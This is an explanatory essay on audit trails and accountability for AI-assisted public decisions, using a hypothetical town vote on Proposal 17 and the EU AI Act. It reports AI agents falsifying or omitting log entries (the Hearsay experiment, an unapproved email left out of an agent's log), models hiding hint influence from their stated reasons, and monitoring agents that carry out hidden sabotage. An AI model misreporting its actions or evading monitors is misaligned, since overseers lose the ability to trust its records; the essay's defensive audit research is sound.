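Public ledgers make these problems harder, because strangers can keep copies indefinitely and no one is clearly in charge. After its public consultation, the EDPB (2026) still recommended permissioned blockchains because they make it easier to allocate responsibilities. The town's five participants could sign an agreement naming one of them to answer erasure requests and requiring the others to delete their copies. That agreement would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the roots from a public chain, which is another reason not to anchor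 anything there that could identify a tenant.

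## What an intact trail leaves unproved

Suppose that nobody has erased anything, every participant opens the entries a tribunal asks for, and every check on the record of Proposal 17 succeeds. The tribunal might conclude that it now knows what happened. Spelled out, its argument looks like this:

1. Every hash, signature and inclusion proof is valid.
2. So the entries are the ones the participants anchored, and nobody has changed them since.
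3. The entries were true when the participants wrote them.
4. The participants entered every event that matters.
5. The reasons in the entries are the ones that produced the scores and votes.
6. Parties whose records agree did not arrange this among themselves, and nobody else used their keys.
7. So the record shows how the town reached its decision.

Valid hashes and signatures support the second statement but not the four after it, any of which can be false in a record that passes every check.

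### Entries that were false from the start

In the *Hearsay* experiment, the coding program's own seal passed verification in all 28 runs with false records. According to Zhao and colleagues, a log outside the program flagged all 28 because the researchers could compare the records with it.

Entries can also be false by mistake. The finance office's software might copy "version 4" from a settings file after the supplier has replaced the model behind that name. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a configuration, which shows what an agent could do, from the record of a run, which shows what it did. The office should therefore log the identifier that the model returns with each answer, although it would still rely on the supplier to return the right one.

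If the evaluator's own software records "approved by the director", the entry shows only that someone using her account pressed a button. An entry in a separate approval system that names the proposal and the vote would be better evidence, but neither entry can show what she understood when she approved the vote.

### Two histories with the same log

An omission leaves no false entry for anyone to find. Zhao and colleagues therefore start with the claim being audited, which an auditor can check only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They adapted this list from the conditions that accountants check before they accept an audit.

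"The finance office evaluated Proposal 17 properly" doesn't specify the version of the rules, the text evaluated, or the number and timing of the runs. An auditor could check the narrower claim that, under version 4 of the town's rules, the finance office ran its evaluator exactly once on the final text before it voted. The model host's request log would settle this claim, and would refute it if it showed a second run on that text before the vote.

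The auditor can find a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call the auditor's rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two possible histories leave identical records, the rule must return the same verdict for both. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, the only sound verdict is therefore "undecidable".

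Their example is an AI agent that needs approval for every email it sends. In one history it sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other it also sends c without approval and leaves c out of its log:

| History | Agent's log | Mail gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a and b | a, b | a, b |
| Agent sends a, b and c | a, b | a, b, c |

An auditor can't distinguish these histories from the agent's log alone, but can do so with the gateway's log, because every outgoing email passes through the gateway and the agent's team doesn't control the gateway. The gateway's entry proves only that the agent sent c. To establish that nobody approved c, the auditor also needs a complete log of approvals from a source the team doesn't control. If that log has no approval for c, "contradicted" is the correct verdict.

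Even a checkpoint held by a witness doesn't change the result, because leaving out c alters none of the entries the agent wrote. One unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, but supporting it takes outside records that would have revealed any such email.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems. *Hearsay* shows that the first assumption can fail, because half of its false records contained an invented sentence. The result therefore covers only omission, and invented entries would only make the auditor's job harder.

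Suppose the finance office runs its evaluator on Proposal 17 three times, gets scores of 44, 58 and 81, and logs only the 81. The entry is true and the log looks the same as it would after a single run, but the score means much less. If each run independently has a 30% chance of scoring above 75, the best of three runs has a 66% chance of doing so (1 − 0.7³), and the best of ten has a 97% chance.

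The host's log would show three requests. The finance office might have a good explanation, for instance that the first two runs used a draft of the proposal. The host should therefore record a hash of each input so that an auditor can check whether all three runs used the final text.

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to a longer hypothetical case, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. They narrow the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, and require each to have a prior approval that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. Three systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway.

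| Email | What the records contain | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on recipient and attachment; approval came four seconds before delivery | Complied |
| Second | The agent logged a click in its own chat window; the server's complete log has no approval | Violated |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval; the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
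| Fourth | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account; the agent's signed log has no such entry | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to contradict the firm's claim about March. The third may well have been approved, so the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, not a violation. The auditor cannot decide the fourth because a person might have used the agent's account. The case is a teaching example, and the researchers have not yet tested how often auditors using the method reach the right verdict.

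### Commitments, sequence numbers and outside records

The town could require the finance office to commit to its evaluator, instructions and price file before the official run, but the office could still test several price files in private and commit to the one with the best score. Requiring the commitment before the final text is released would limit this testing, but the housing office writes the text and could test it against its own evaluator before releasing it.

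The rule could also require every participant to log five runs and report the average, so that one lucky score would matter less. Without further controls, though, the finance office could run its evaluator fifty times and log the best five. If all five participants helped generate the random seeds, that would prevent this for the official runs, provided the software is otherwise repeatable.

Sequence numbers expose entries that someone deletes later, but they don't expose an unlogged run if the software assigns a number only when it writes the result. The software should take a number and anchor a "started" entry before the run, when nobody knows the score. The office then has to explain any run that started but has no result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests markers at the start and end of each phase of an agent's work, because without them an auditor can't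 tell a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. But an office that controls its own computers can run a second copy of the evaluator with the markers switched off.

Outside records are the strongest of these remedies because the finance office doesn't write them. The auditor should compare them with the office's log in both directions. If a logged run has no matching request at the host, the office may have invented it. If the host has a request that is missing from the office's log, the office has probably left out a run. Zhao and colleagues take this two-way check from financial auditing, where auditors normally test both whether recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

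The comparison covers only runs that went through the host. The finance office could do its trial runs on another company's model or under an employee's private account. The disability council could best protect patients' medical statements by running its evaluator on its own machines, but there would then be no host, and an auditor would have the least to compare with the council's log. Nobody could confirm or refute the council's claim to have run the evaluator once unless someone else observed the machine.

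### Reasons that may not explain the score

Even with a complete record of the runs, an auditor may not learn why the evaluator scored Proposal 17 at 81. A language model generates both the score and the reasons, and the reasons may leave out whatever determined the score.

To test whether a model's written reasons disclose what influenced its answer, researchers have added a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer. They check whether the model's answer moves towards the hint and, if so, whether its reasons mention it. Models have often followed such hints without mentioning them. Models that write out long reasoning before answering tend to mention hints more often, but still omit them in many cases. The rate varies so much with the model and the type of hint that results for one model are weak evidence about another.

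The town can run the same kind of test on its own evaluators. An auditor could add the sentence "the housing office strongly supports this proposal" to the finance office's input, run the evaluator twenty times with it and twenty times without it, and compare the average scores. If the sentence raises the score but doesn't appear in the logged reasons, those reasons are incomplete. If it makes no difference, the auditor has ruled out one hidden influence, but others may remain.

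Better records of the run don't solve this problem. In PROV, the finance office can state that the score derives from the prices, but that is only the office's claim. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced both the score and the reasons, but not that the reasons explain the score. People can also leave reasons out. The director may have approved the yes vote because she wanted the housing office's support on next year's budget, but logged only the evaluator's arguments about the cost of delay.

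### Collusion and lost keys

How much an outside record proves depends on how independent its keeper is of the people being audited. In the email case, Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent's team can't influence the mail gateway or the approval server. But other teams at the same firm run both systems, so a manager in charge of all of them could tell them to produce matching records. For Proposal 17, the hosting company would be a better source than another department of the finance office. But the company still wants to keep the office as a customer, and the town should take that into account if the company and the office ever both disagree with a third party.

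Participants can also collude without falsifying a record. The finance office and the independent reviewer might agree by phone to support Proposal 17, then run their evaluators, log the results accurately and vote as arranged. Every entry would be true, but the evaluations would have played no part in the votes. Sealed votes would stop either from copying the other's published choice, but not from agreeing beforehand.

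Two evaluations can fail in the same way even if nobody colludes. If the finance office and the reviewer rent the same model, both may miss the same flaw. Readers might then treat the two yes votes as independent confirmations when both result from the same mistake. The participants should disclose on the shared ledger which model family they use, or at least let the arbiter check whether any of them share one.

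A thief with the finance office's signing key could vote in its name, but the office could also regret its own vote and falsely blame a thief. The order of entries on the ledger settles some of these disputes, since a vote recorded in March can't have been cast by someone who stole the key in June. But the ledger doesn't show when the theft took place. The town could rule that signatures count until the owner reports the theft on the ledger, which would give each participant a reason to guard its key and report a loss quickly.

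Losing a signing key does less damage if nobody else finds it. Readers can still check old signatures with the public key, and the participants can add a new key to the roll. Losing the key to an encrypted local log is worse, because the office can no longer read its entries.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues, whose framework underlies the work on auditable claims, ask what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent's action. Their verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence resists tampering. Each part requires a different property of the record:

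| Property | Auditor's question | How the record of Proposal 17 could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a run but not its score |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the director first refused to approve the vote |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | The approval has no time, so nobody can tell whether it came before the vote |
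| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the evaluator but not the official who ran it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

They argue that each property can fail while the other four hold, so a log with excellent integrity can still be useless for a particular question. They prove a simple version of this for rules that a program can check. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance is undecidable, however many other events the log holds. The missing approval time in the table is an example.

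The framework also has measures for each property. One measure of action recoverability is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, so a finance office that logs one of three runs would score one third. But an auditor who has only the office's log can't calculate that share, because it depends on how many runs took place. The measure is useful in an experiment, where the researchers know what the agent did, or when an outside record supplies the total. Integrity is easier to grade from the log alone. The framework's integrity scale runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, so the finance office's incomplete log could get the top grade if it were signed.

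Nian and colleagues support their position with three kinds of evidence. They report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agent systems lack basic prerequisites for an audit, although a count of security problems doesn't measure auditability directly. In a second test, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. In controlled experiments with missing logs, they could recover part of the information needed to assign responsibility, which may help an investigation but doesn't restore the evidence an auditor would need for a firm verdict.

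None of the existing approaches they compared had all five properties, and only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. Context was the other property designers most often neglected. This matters for Proposal 17 because a participant has most reason to leave out retries and refused approvals.

### When the auditor reads a summary

Auditors seldom have time to read every entry, and new questions come up later. Two years from now, the town might ban evaluators from using tenants' names and want to know whether any earlier evaluation had used them. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary written in advance is good enough for such checks. The paper calls the summary a ledger, but it is a private account of one agent's work, unrelated to a shared ledger of votes.

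One study used 900 records of AI agents from three existing collections. SHADE-Arena has records of agents that sometimes carry out a hidden harmful task, while τ-bench and τ²-bench test agents in customer service. A language model with 12 billion parameters read each record once, without knowing the policies, and wrote an account of about 1,100 tokens. The same model then checked only that account against each policy and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For comparison, it also checked the full record against each policy.

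The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a record that broke a policy got a higher suspicion score than one that obeyed it, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. Selected results, including a separate test on agents that operate a computer, were:

| Task | Summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on single actions, τ-bench | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| The same policies without the names of software tools | 0.920 | 0.769 |
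| Policies that combine several facts, SHADE-Arena | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Sabotage by agents operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The summary was significantly more accurate on four of eight sets of policies, and the researchers detected no difference on the other four. Checking eight policies on a SHADE-Arena record took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a summary, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading the full record each time. A single check took slightly more tokens with a summary than without one.

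The summary beat the record it came from, seemingly because the long records made the relevant facts harder for the model to find. When the researchers had the model list the relevant actions before judging the full record, the difference was no longer significant. The advantage also depended on what the summary kept. In a check of 611 actions, the prose account kept the recipient, amount or file next to the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for a version with fixed headings. In one example, the version with fixed headings merged ten purchases into a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule required.

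Summaries did worse when the evidence was in long files or in the wording of messages. On two policies that required judging content, such as whether an agent had shared someone's private information, accuracy was 0.127 lower with the summary than with the full record. In τ²-bench, where customers also perform some actions, summaries often left out who had acted, and the reader blamed the agent for things the customer had done.

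For Proposal 17, a summary could therefore work well for finding every evaluation that used a certain price list, but poorly for finding out whether the finance office's evaluator had noticed the problem for wheelchair users and dismissed it, since that depends on a few sentences in a long answer. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the full records and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. They didn't test agents that try to keep evidence out of the summary. The participants in Proposal 17 would be summarising their own conduct, so the town should let an auditor produce the summary from the full log.

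### Being on record and having influence

A record can be true, complete and easy to search without showing that anyone considered the contributions in it. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* points out that organisations can now produce workshop reports and lists of themes in minutes. A long record is therefore weak evidence that people shaped the result.

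Canada's consultation on its AI strategy in October 2025 drew about 64,600 responses from more than 11,000 people. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the government used several language models to sort the responses into themes, with human checks. Officials aimed for a success rate of at least 90% but did not explain how they had measured success. Their summary describes respondents' views without saying how many people held each one.

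Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries on two topics, education and trust in AI, with 5,253 submissions from 2,861 people. He used an embedding model, software that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the first version of the study, a submission's coverage was its similarity to the closest of the summary's six sentences:

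```
cᵢ = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)
```

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for submission i, sⱼ is the list for summary sentence j, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts are very similar in meaning.

The latest account of the study, an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The first version, from April 2026, reported the opposite, with coverage 9.1% below a random baseline for education and 8.0% below it for trust. That baseline replaced the six summary sentences with six randomly chosen participants' submissions. A submission could combine up to three answers, so it may have covered more subjects than a summary sentence, which would have favoured the baseline. The study therefore no longer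 supports the claim that a random selection of submissions would have represented people better than the official text.

In the newer account, low coverage is still concentrated in some groups of submissions, especially those that criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight. In the April version, 78.6% and 88.1% of these two groups fell below the threshold for "exclusion", compared with none of the 335 submissions on workforce skills. The overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are less informative because Mahajan set the threshold at one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of cases in any bell-shaped distribution fall below that line. According to the newer abstract, excerpts from submissions could achieve better coverage than official summaries of the same length, even for the worst-covered submissions, so lack of space doesn't explain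 the gaps.

Coverage measures whether a summary discusses a similar subject, so a sentence that rejects a view can still cover it. In the April version, for example, a language model classified one of the six sentences on education as endorsing a position that the people with the most similar submissions had opposed.

The government also asked 28 experts for advice and published all 32 of their papers. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared these with the official summary and found that it had softened their criticism and disagreements. For example, the summary did not acknowledge that some experts blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions for holding Canada back. Geist, a law professor, relied on AI-generated summaries of the papers, which could have introduced their own distortions. But the papers are public, so anyone can check his conclusions against them.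 The town should likewise publish the text of each objection next to the arbiter's account of it.

Readers can partly test how each entry influenced the outcome of Proposal 17 by repeating the count without it. If they remove the disability council's objection, the 3–2 majority adopts the original text, so the objection changed the outcome under version 4 of the rule. If they remove the tenants' union's vote instead, the count is 3–1, four participants still meet the quorum, and the objection still sends the matter to the arbiter, so the union's vote did not change the formal result.

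This test doesn't cover what happened during the arbitration. The union also sent the arbiter a confidential submission, and a complaint from one of its members may have given her the idea of a minimum rank for lift faults. Or she may have settled on that remedy before reading anything from the union or the council. The ledger holds her published reasons, but these, like an evaluator's, may leave out what persuaded her.

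## When a record makes someone answerable

Two years after the vote on Proposal 17, a tenant who uses a wheelchair reports a broken lift. The housing office has just installed version 8.1 of its ranking software, although that version failed the test for access faults and doesn't apply the minimum rank the arbiter set. Her request drops down the list, and she can't leave her building for five weeks. The ledger still contains the disability council's objection, the arbiter's ruling and the amended text, all with valid signatures. But nobody has explained to her what went wrong or offered to put it right.

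Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor could be the housing office, and the forum could be a tribunal, an elected council or a regulator. An office that publishes every log but answers to no forum is transparent, but it is not accountable by this definition.

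### Who has to answer

When the tenant complains, the housing office may reply that the software supplier removed the minimum rank, and the supplier may say that the office approved the release. Both may point out that other bodies helped decide the formula. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that a forum struggles to hold any of them responsible.

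Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member for everything, or each member for their own part. The shared ledger helps most with the last, because it shows which body voted for which text under which rule. The disability council voted no and warned of this kind of delay, so a tribunal that blamed all five participants equally would treat it unfairly.

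But the vote settled only how the town ranks repairs in general. The software's ranking of this tenant's request two years later was a separate decision, and the record of Proposal 17 doesn't include it. To connect the two decisions, the housing office would have to log each ranking with the software version and a reference to the amended text, and also log who approved version 8.1.

Even if the office did both, the trail would supply only part of what Bovens's definition requires:

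| Step | What the two layers supply | What else the tenant needs |
|---|---|---|
| The actor explains its conduct | The amended text, the arbiter's reasons, the failed test, the log of her request | Someone with a duty to explain them to her |
| The forum asks questions | Commitments that identify the entries to ask for | A tribunal that will hear her and can order disclosure |
| The forum judges | The rule in force, and the order of events | A standard for how quickly the office had to act |
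| The actor faces consequences | Nothing directly | Someone with the power to order a repair, compensation or a software change |

The trail is most useful for judging whether someone is answerable. If the ledger recorded the failed test before the installation, the office can't plausibly claim it had no warning.

The tenant is in a weaker position because she isn't a participant and may not be able to read the shared ledger. The town's rules should let anyone affected by a ranking see the entries behind it, or at least let the disability council ask on her behalf. The consequences have to come from outside the trail. Mushkani's voucher, which would pause a function that fails its test, comes closest, but it binds the housing office only if the office has agreed to honour it.

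### Following the data across organisations

A phone app takes the tenant's report, a database assigns it a category, the ranking software scores it, and another program sends the list to contractors. If the app files every broken lift under "communal areas", the ranking software can't identify a fault that traps someone at home, and an auditor who studies only the formula will find nothing wrong.

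*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) centres on this kind of problem. It argues that research on accountable algorithms has concentrated on the inside of models and neglected the data that flow between systems. Those flows often become invisible once they cross from one organisation to another. Decision provenance means using provenance methods to record the chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. The record also includes decisions that people made while designing the system. If the app's supplier passes personal data to the housing office, for example, both should have a record of when it did so, on what basis and under what conditions.

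A tribunal could trace such records back from the late repair to the app or to version 8.1 to find out which organisation owes the tenant an explanation. The housing office could also trace them forward from version 8.1 to every other request that version ranked, which would help the office find tenants who suffered the same delay and never complained.

Singh and colleagues point out that who is responsible depends on the setting, since the same organisation may have to answer to its users under a contract and to a regulator under a statute. They don't claim that technology can settle the question. Their paper argues for further research and doesn't test how often provenance records lead an investigator to the right organisation.

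A later paper by the same three researchers, *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021), widens the idea to "reviewability", which means keeping enough technical and organisational records for others to review a system as a whole. For the housing office, these records would include why it bought the software, what risks it assessed and who decided to install version 8.1 despite the failed test. A record of only the software's inputs and outputs would omit all of this.

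Norval and colleagues say these records should be relevant to the kind of accountability at stake, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who are owed an account. Accuracy includes being complete and representative, which hashes and signatures can't guarantee. The two-layer trail is reasonably proportionate because the medical statements stay private. But it is hard to understand, at least for the tenant, who would learn little from an inclusion proof or 60 lines of PROV.

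Even sparse records can be useful. In one example, a reviewer learns only that one organisation used another's AI service and passed the result to a third. The reviewer can still see where a problem may have started and whom to question next.

### Seeing a system without controlling it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system does not always enable people to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, and several apply to Proposal 17. If the housing office publishes the failed test and nothing happens, tenants may become more cynical. An office can also release so many documents that nobody finds the important one. Disclosure often leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, and a tenant stuck in her flat may lack the time or expertise. Software also changes, so an accurate account of version 8.0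 may be misleading a month later.

Reviewability addresses part of this objection. Norval and colleagues agree that transparency alone can't solve problems, and they recommend selecting and presenting information for a particular audience instead of exposing everything. Ananny and Crawford themselves suggest examining the people and institutions connected to a system as well as its inner workings. Decision provenance is one way to do that.

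The point about control holds even with better records. Under version 3 of the town's voting rule, the disability council would have seen everything without changing anything. It had influence because version 4 let it suspend a majority.

The record still matters once someone has such a power. An arbiter who couldn't establish which text the participants had voted on would have to take the housing office's word for it. It is less clear whether records also make organisations behave better. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves the effect of audit trails on behaviour to future field experiments.

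### From a provenance record to a letter

The tenant needs a few sentences about her own request. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis et al., 2022) describes how engineers can generate them from a PROV record. Luc Moreau, who co-wrote the paper, also co-edited PROV's data model.

The work begins with a lawyer or another expert, who lists the explanations that the law or the organisation requires. For each, the expert states the minimum content and writes a sample sentence. One requirement for a credit card application, based on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, is to tell the applicant the main data used. An engineer then turns the requirements into software. For the housing office, the steps might look like this:

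| Step | What the engineer makes | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model the provenance | Templates with blanks that the application fills in as it runs | Links from the position on the list to the fault category, waiting time, cost of delay and software version |
| Write the query | A search that starts at the decision and finds the data for the sentence | All the facts linked to her position |
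| Plan the explanation | A sentence structure with variables | "We ranked your request using [facts]" |
| Deploy the service | A program that receives logs and returns explanations | The text of a letter or web page |

Finally, the people responsible for the application check whether the explanations suit their readers. The same sentence plan can serve several audiences, for example by referring to "your credit score" for a customer and "the borrower's credit score" for a bank employee.

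Huynh and colleagues chose templates over generative AI because a legal explanation must be precise and not misleading, and language models sometimes produce false statements. With templates, an engineer can trace a mistake in the letter to the logged data, the query or the sentence plan.

The method can still overstate what the record proves. In the credit card example, the query follows PROV's derivation links over any number of steps, and the applicant then reads that the records it found affected the score. But derivation in PROV isn't transitive, so a record several steps back may have had no effect. The housing office could make the same mistake by telling a tenant that her waiting time affected her position when the minimum rank alone had determined it.

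Huynh and colleagues tried the method on two applications, credit cards and the allocation of school places. A credit agency and a local education authority helped design the scenarios but couldn't share real personal data, so the researchers simulated both decision processes with invented data.

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
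| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Engineers' time | 29.6 person-days | 3.2 person-days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit card work took longer partly because the team was still building the explanation service, so the school figure is the better guide to how long the work would take a second organisation. At two hours a sentence, a ten-sentence letter for the housing office would take just under three working days.

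That estimate is optimistic in some respects. The researchers did the engineering themselves and knew the method well. They estimated their hours from the first and last changes to the project files and the share of time each engineer had spent on the project. The figures also leave out the legal analysis and the work of connecting the service to a real decision system.

In interviews and focus groups, eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team were overwhelmingly positive about the explanations. These were the organisations' own people, so the result doesn't show whether a rejected applicant or a disappointed parent would understand the letter or know how to challenge the decision.

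The project's edit history also shows that the engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the provenance record lacked data needed for a sentence. Because they were using a simulation, they could add the missing field and run it again. A housing office that discovers the gap after a tenant complains may be unable to recover the data, so it should draft the letters before deciding what to log.

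### Recording what changes after the vote

The town approved a minimum rank, but version 8.1 dropped it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* covers such changes over the life of a language model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Its design has three layers, called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software log technical events, such as a training run, a new version or a change to the model's instructions. People log their own decisions through a separate tool. An "approval" names who authorised a step and for what purpose. A "risk waiver" records an exception to the normal controls and the limits of that exception, and an "attestation" is a signed-off statement, for instance that a dataset's licence permits its use. The store layer keeps the technical events and the human decisions in one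 hash-chained log. In the use layer, auditors check the chain, reconstruct what was running on a given date and compare versions.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model and instructions the chatbot was using at the time, and who had approved them. They can look this up in an audit trail, but they still have to interview staff and study the conversation to find out why the customer got that advice. According to the paper, the trail shows a sequence of events but doesn't establish that one caused another.

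The housing office could use the same scheme for its ranking software, even if it contains no language model. A waiver for version 8.1 would name the person who accepted the failed test and give her reasons and an end date. The design also allows stricter rules for particular sectors, such as requiring an approval before any installation. The town could go further and require a passed access test, so that anyone could see from the log that a missing one was a breach.

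Organisations that can't share their raw logs can publish signed references and short summaries, much as the five participants anchor their local logs. The paper also allows a neutral party to run a common ledger. It doesn't provide for votes among equals or objections that suspend a decision, so its approach would complement the record of Proposal 17 without replacing it.

The researchers wrote a small open-source library to show that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements. They also rely on the hash chain to reveal missing entries, but it can't detect entries removed from the end of the log, so the housing office would need to anchor this log as well.

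### What the EU's AI Act requires

So far the housing office has kept records because the town's rules or good practice recommend it. The EU's AI Act requires some logging for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment, and systems that are part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on the market and while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Dropping the minimum rank could be a substantial modification if the original assessment hadn't planned for it and it affected the system's compliance with the Act.

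The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months would be too short for many disputes about Proposal 17. If the housing office deletes its logs after six months and a tenant sues a year after her accident, the anchors can't restore the logs. The town should keep the relevant logs for as long as tenants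 can bring a claim.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply, as National Law Review reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

The Act's logging duties may not cover the housing office's software. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance and services, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance in this context. A tenant could argue that a ranking that delays her repair by five weeks in effect denies her the service. The office could reply that the software decides when she gets a repair, not whether she is eligible for one. The five evaluators that assessed Proposal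 17 are even less likely to count as high-risk, because they judged a general policy rather than an individual's case.

Neither these provisions nor the GDPR articles discussed below mention hash chains, Merkle trees or PROV. Article 12 doesn't require tamper evidence, so an ordinary log file could satisfy its wording. But it does require a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a regulator might conclude that a file its owner can rewrite isn't good enough for a system that affects people's safety.

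*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors aren't enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or ineffective oversight. For the housing office, this would mean logging whether an official checked the ranking and could have changed it. The argument fits the purposes in Article 12, but it is an interpretation, since the article doesn't list such events.

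### Draft formats for the logs

The AI Act leaves the log format to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Following it would be voluntary, but if the EU adopts a version as a harmonised standard and lists it in the Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider that follows that version meets the requirements it covers.

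Other proposals come from individuals. Kamimura's provenance framework, for example, is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. SCITT is a published standard, but it doesn't specify what an AI system's log should contain.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents. Each record has eleven required fields, including the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The seven types of action include decisions, delegations to another agent and escalations to a human. The record of an escalation must include the recipient and the reason. The March 2026 version was a personal submission that the IETF had not endorsed, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

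The draft is an unreliable guide to the law. It gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the logging duties, but the Omnibus has superseded that date. It also claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, wording that was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal but isn't in the final law. Finally, it treats recording the period of each use as a general duty, when this applies only to remote biometric identification.

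*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) addresses a different problem: the evidence about one decision is often scattered across several systems. A model's log has its prediction, a rule engine's log has the rules it applied, and a manager's approval may be stored elsewhere. The paper's Decision Event Schema puts these into a single record with ten required fields. If a person overrides the software, the record must also include the original result, the new result, and the person's identity and reasons.

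The schema would suit the tenant's case better than Sharif's format in one respect, because it has a field for earlier decisions that influenced the present one. The ranking of her request could therefore refer directly to the arbiter's ruling. The schema also lists voting as a way of combining several results, but neither format has a dedicated field for ballots or rights objections.

Solozobov lets organisations save time and storage by keeping less information about routine decisions. A lightweight record takes an estimated 200 to 500 bytes and can omit the inputs, while a full one takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. The choice depends partly on how risky the decision seems, so there could be the least evidence about people whose risk the software has underestimated. If the housing office used the danger score to choose, it would keep only a lightweight record for the tenant who couldn't leave her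 building, because lift faults score low. Solozobov recommends recording more than the minimum for every decision by a high-risk system, which would reduce this problem.

His performance figures are estimates based on other people's systems, and he had not yet measured his own design when he published them. He expects to log 3 to 13 full records per second in a simple hash chain, so 40,000 repair requests would take between 50 minutes and nearly four hours. He also describes tamper resistance as a requirement of Article 12, although the article doesn't include it.

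### The tenant's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act can give the tenant a right to an explanation if the ranking software is an Annex III system. A log kept for regulators doesn't give her that right. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and other EU or national law can restrict it.

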